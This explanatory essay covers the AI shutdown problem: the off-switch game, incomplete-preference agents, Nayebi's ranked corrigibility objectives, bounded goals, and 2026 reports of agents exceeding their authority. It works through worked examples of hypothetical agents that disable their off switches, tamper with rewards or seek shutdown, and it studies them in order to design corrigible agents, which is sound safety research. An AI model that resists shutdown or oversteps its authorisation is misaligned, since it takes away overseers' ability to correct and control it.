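If an agent can go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw, people need to be able to stop it. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step of work, with a discount factor of 0.99. Working forever is worth 100 and being switched off is worth 0, so the agent will disable its off switch even if doing so reduces its total reward by 5. The designer could make it indifferent to shutdown by giving it a reward of 100 when it is switched off. But if that reward is only 90, the agent still disables the switch, and if it is 110, the agent tries to get itself switched off. The reward needed to keep the agent indifferent changes whenever its expected future reward from working does.

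In the off-switch game, an agent with one objective has a better reason to accept the switch. It wants whatever the human wants, but isn't sure what that is. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20 to the human. Acting at once is worth −5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for permission is worth 5 on average if the human allows the action only when it is good, so the agent waits.

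This result depends on whether the agent or the human knows more. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5. If the human mistakenly blocks a fifth of good actions, waiting is worth only 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6, so the agent acts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies agents and humans who each have private information. It warns that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, in which case an agent that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff may be acting against the human's wishes.

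The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for a more general obstacle. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his six assumptions, including that an agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which options are available, and that the agent plans backwards from the last step. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to do more good running than switched off will prevent its shutdown, and one that expects the opposite will cause it.

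His remedy is an agent with incomplete preferences. It ranks histories of the same length, but has no preference between a short history, in which somebody switches it off early, and a longer one. Such an agent could still disable the switch, because it may choose either of two options when it prefers neither. It therefore also needs a rule to ignore how likely an early shutdown is.

Suppose somebody may switch a robot off at noon. The robot can leave the switch alone or spend part of the morning disabling it. The table shows how much work it completes in each case. The last column averages the work completed if the robot is switched off at noon and if it runs all day.

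| Choice | Chance of shutdown | Work if switched off | Work if left on | Ordinary average | Average that ignores the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch | 50 per cent | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Disable the switch | 1 per cent | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.48 | 1.5 |

An ordinary agent disables its off switch. An agent that is neutral about being shut down leaves the switch alone, because disabling it would mean getting less work done whether or not anyone switches the agent off. The neutral agent still prefers to get more work done, so it remains useful. The drawback is that it plans for an early shutdown even when one is very unlikely.

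No reward for a single run can reproduce this rule. The agent would maximise its expected reward, the average over possible histories weighted by their probabilities, so it would gain by making histories with higher rewards more likely.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats every act as a pair consisting of a shutdown instruction and a task. It requires a person's preferences about tasks and their preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which no amount of one thing can make up for a loss of another, as in a lexicographic ordering.

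### Ranked safety objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) combines a ranking with a weighted sum. He starts from five conditions that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for a "corrigible" agent, one that people can correct. Such an agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, not try to get the button pressed, build only successors that obey the same commands, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

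Nayebi first proves that no single stream of reward can meet all five conditions across a certain class of environments. In these environments, shutdown earns 0 for ever, some disasters earn a positive reward, and one action, tampering, replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward. Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the constant is 2.1. An agent that never tampers can earn a discounted total of at most 10, while tampering earns a discounted total of 18.9 from the next step onwards.

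This proof depends mostly on assuming that the agent values the rewards it would receive after tampering and that the designer has given disasters a positive score. It is therefore a good argument against carelessly designed rewards, but a weaker one against scalar rewards in general.

In his own design, the agent has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for a human's permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, not closing off future options, and doing its task. The value of the task always lies between −B and B. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that a lower objective never outweighs a higher one.

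For example, suppose B is 10 and the smallest penalty for closing off options is 0.5. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy the theorem's conditions. An agent that acts without permission goes from +1 to −1 on the top objective, which lowers its reward by 146. Under those conditions, it can gain at most 84 from truthfulness, 41 from caution and 20 from the task, or 145 in all, so it always waits.

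The designer can calculate this drawback in advance because the task has a known maximum value. The calculation still depends on small differences. If the smallest penalty for closing off options were 0.01, the fourth weight would have to exceed 2,000, and the weights above it would have to rise too.

Nayebi objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback merges all norms into one learned score, with no guarantee that obeying the off switch will outweigh completing the task. His own agent also maximises a single number assigned to each history, so his theorem supports a carefully built scalar at least as much as separate rewards. Separating the objectives helps because developers can learn and check each one by itself.

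He also proves that small errors do limited damage. With the weights above, the probability of failure is at most about 3 × (planning error + 4 × modelling error). If both errors are 0.01, the limit is about 15 per cent. That is not very reassuring, because the modelling error is the largest mistake on any possible history, and the best history here scores 125. Larger gaps between the weights would lower the multiplier but also magnify mistakes in the objectives they apply to. Another theorem extends the approach to agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves.

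Nayebi shows that an agent can be obedient without being beneficial, or the reverse. His guarantee that people benefit on average requires an overseer who always stops harmful actions. Waiting for permission is also the wrong policy when an accident is about to happen. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules, although such checks are feasible over a limited number of steps.

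### Goals with an upper limit

Nayebi's limit on the value of the task suggests a simpler safeguard. Suppose the pebble collector earns 1 if it has at least 100 pebbles at the end of the day, and nothing extra for more. The task is then worth at most 1, so a penalty of 100 for a violation deters any act with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing one. The agent also no longer gains by quarrying a mountain for extra pebbles.

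An agent that gets a reward of 1 for having at least 100 pebbles may still do more than it needs to. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that it has 100, counting again or collecting a few spare pebbles might make it 99.99 per cent sure, which raises its expected reward by 0.0009. If no other action would gain it more, it will keep counting and collecting. A small penalty for effort, such as 0.01 per action, stops this.

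Homeostatic goals go further by making an excess as bad as a shortage. Under the kind of drive that Keramati and Gutkin describe for animals, an agent with a set point of 100 pebbles would lose reward by collecting the 101st. If the drive adds up the squared deviations from several set points, it also discourages the agent from sacrificing one need to another. Missing one target by 10 and hitting another gives a penalty of 100, while missing both by 5 gives a penalty of 50. This reward is still a single number. However, it doesn't make the agent accept shutdown. If the tide keeps carrying pebbles away, the agent has a reason to stay switched on so it can replace them.

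### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2026, several developers reported that their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do. Since developers usually train such agents on one combined score, these reports are evidence that the usual method doesn't reliably keep agents within their limits. They don't show that separate rewards would have done better. The cause might be a missing objective, a weight that was too low, or a motive that training accidentally strengthened, and all of these could also affect an agent with a vector reward. To test whether combining the signals was at fault, a developer would have to train two agents on the same signals, combined for one and kept separate for the other, and then give both the same opportunities to overstep.
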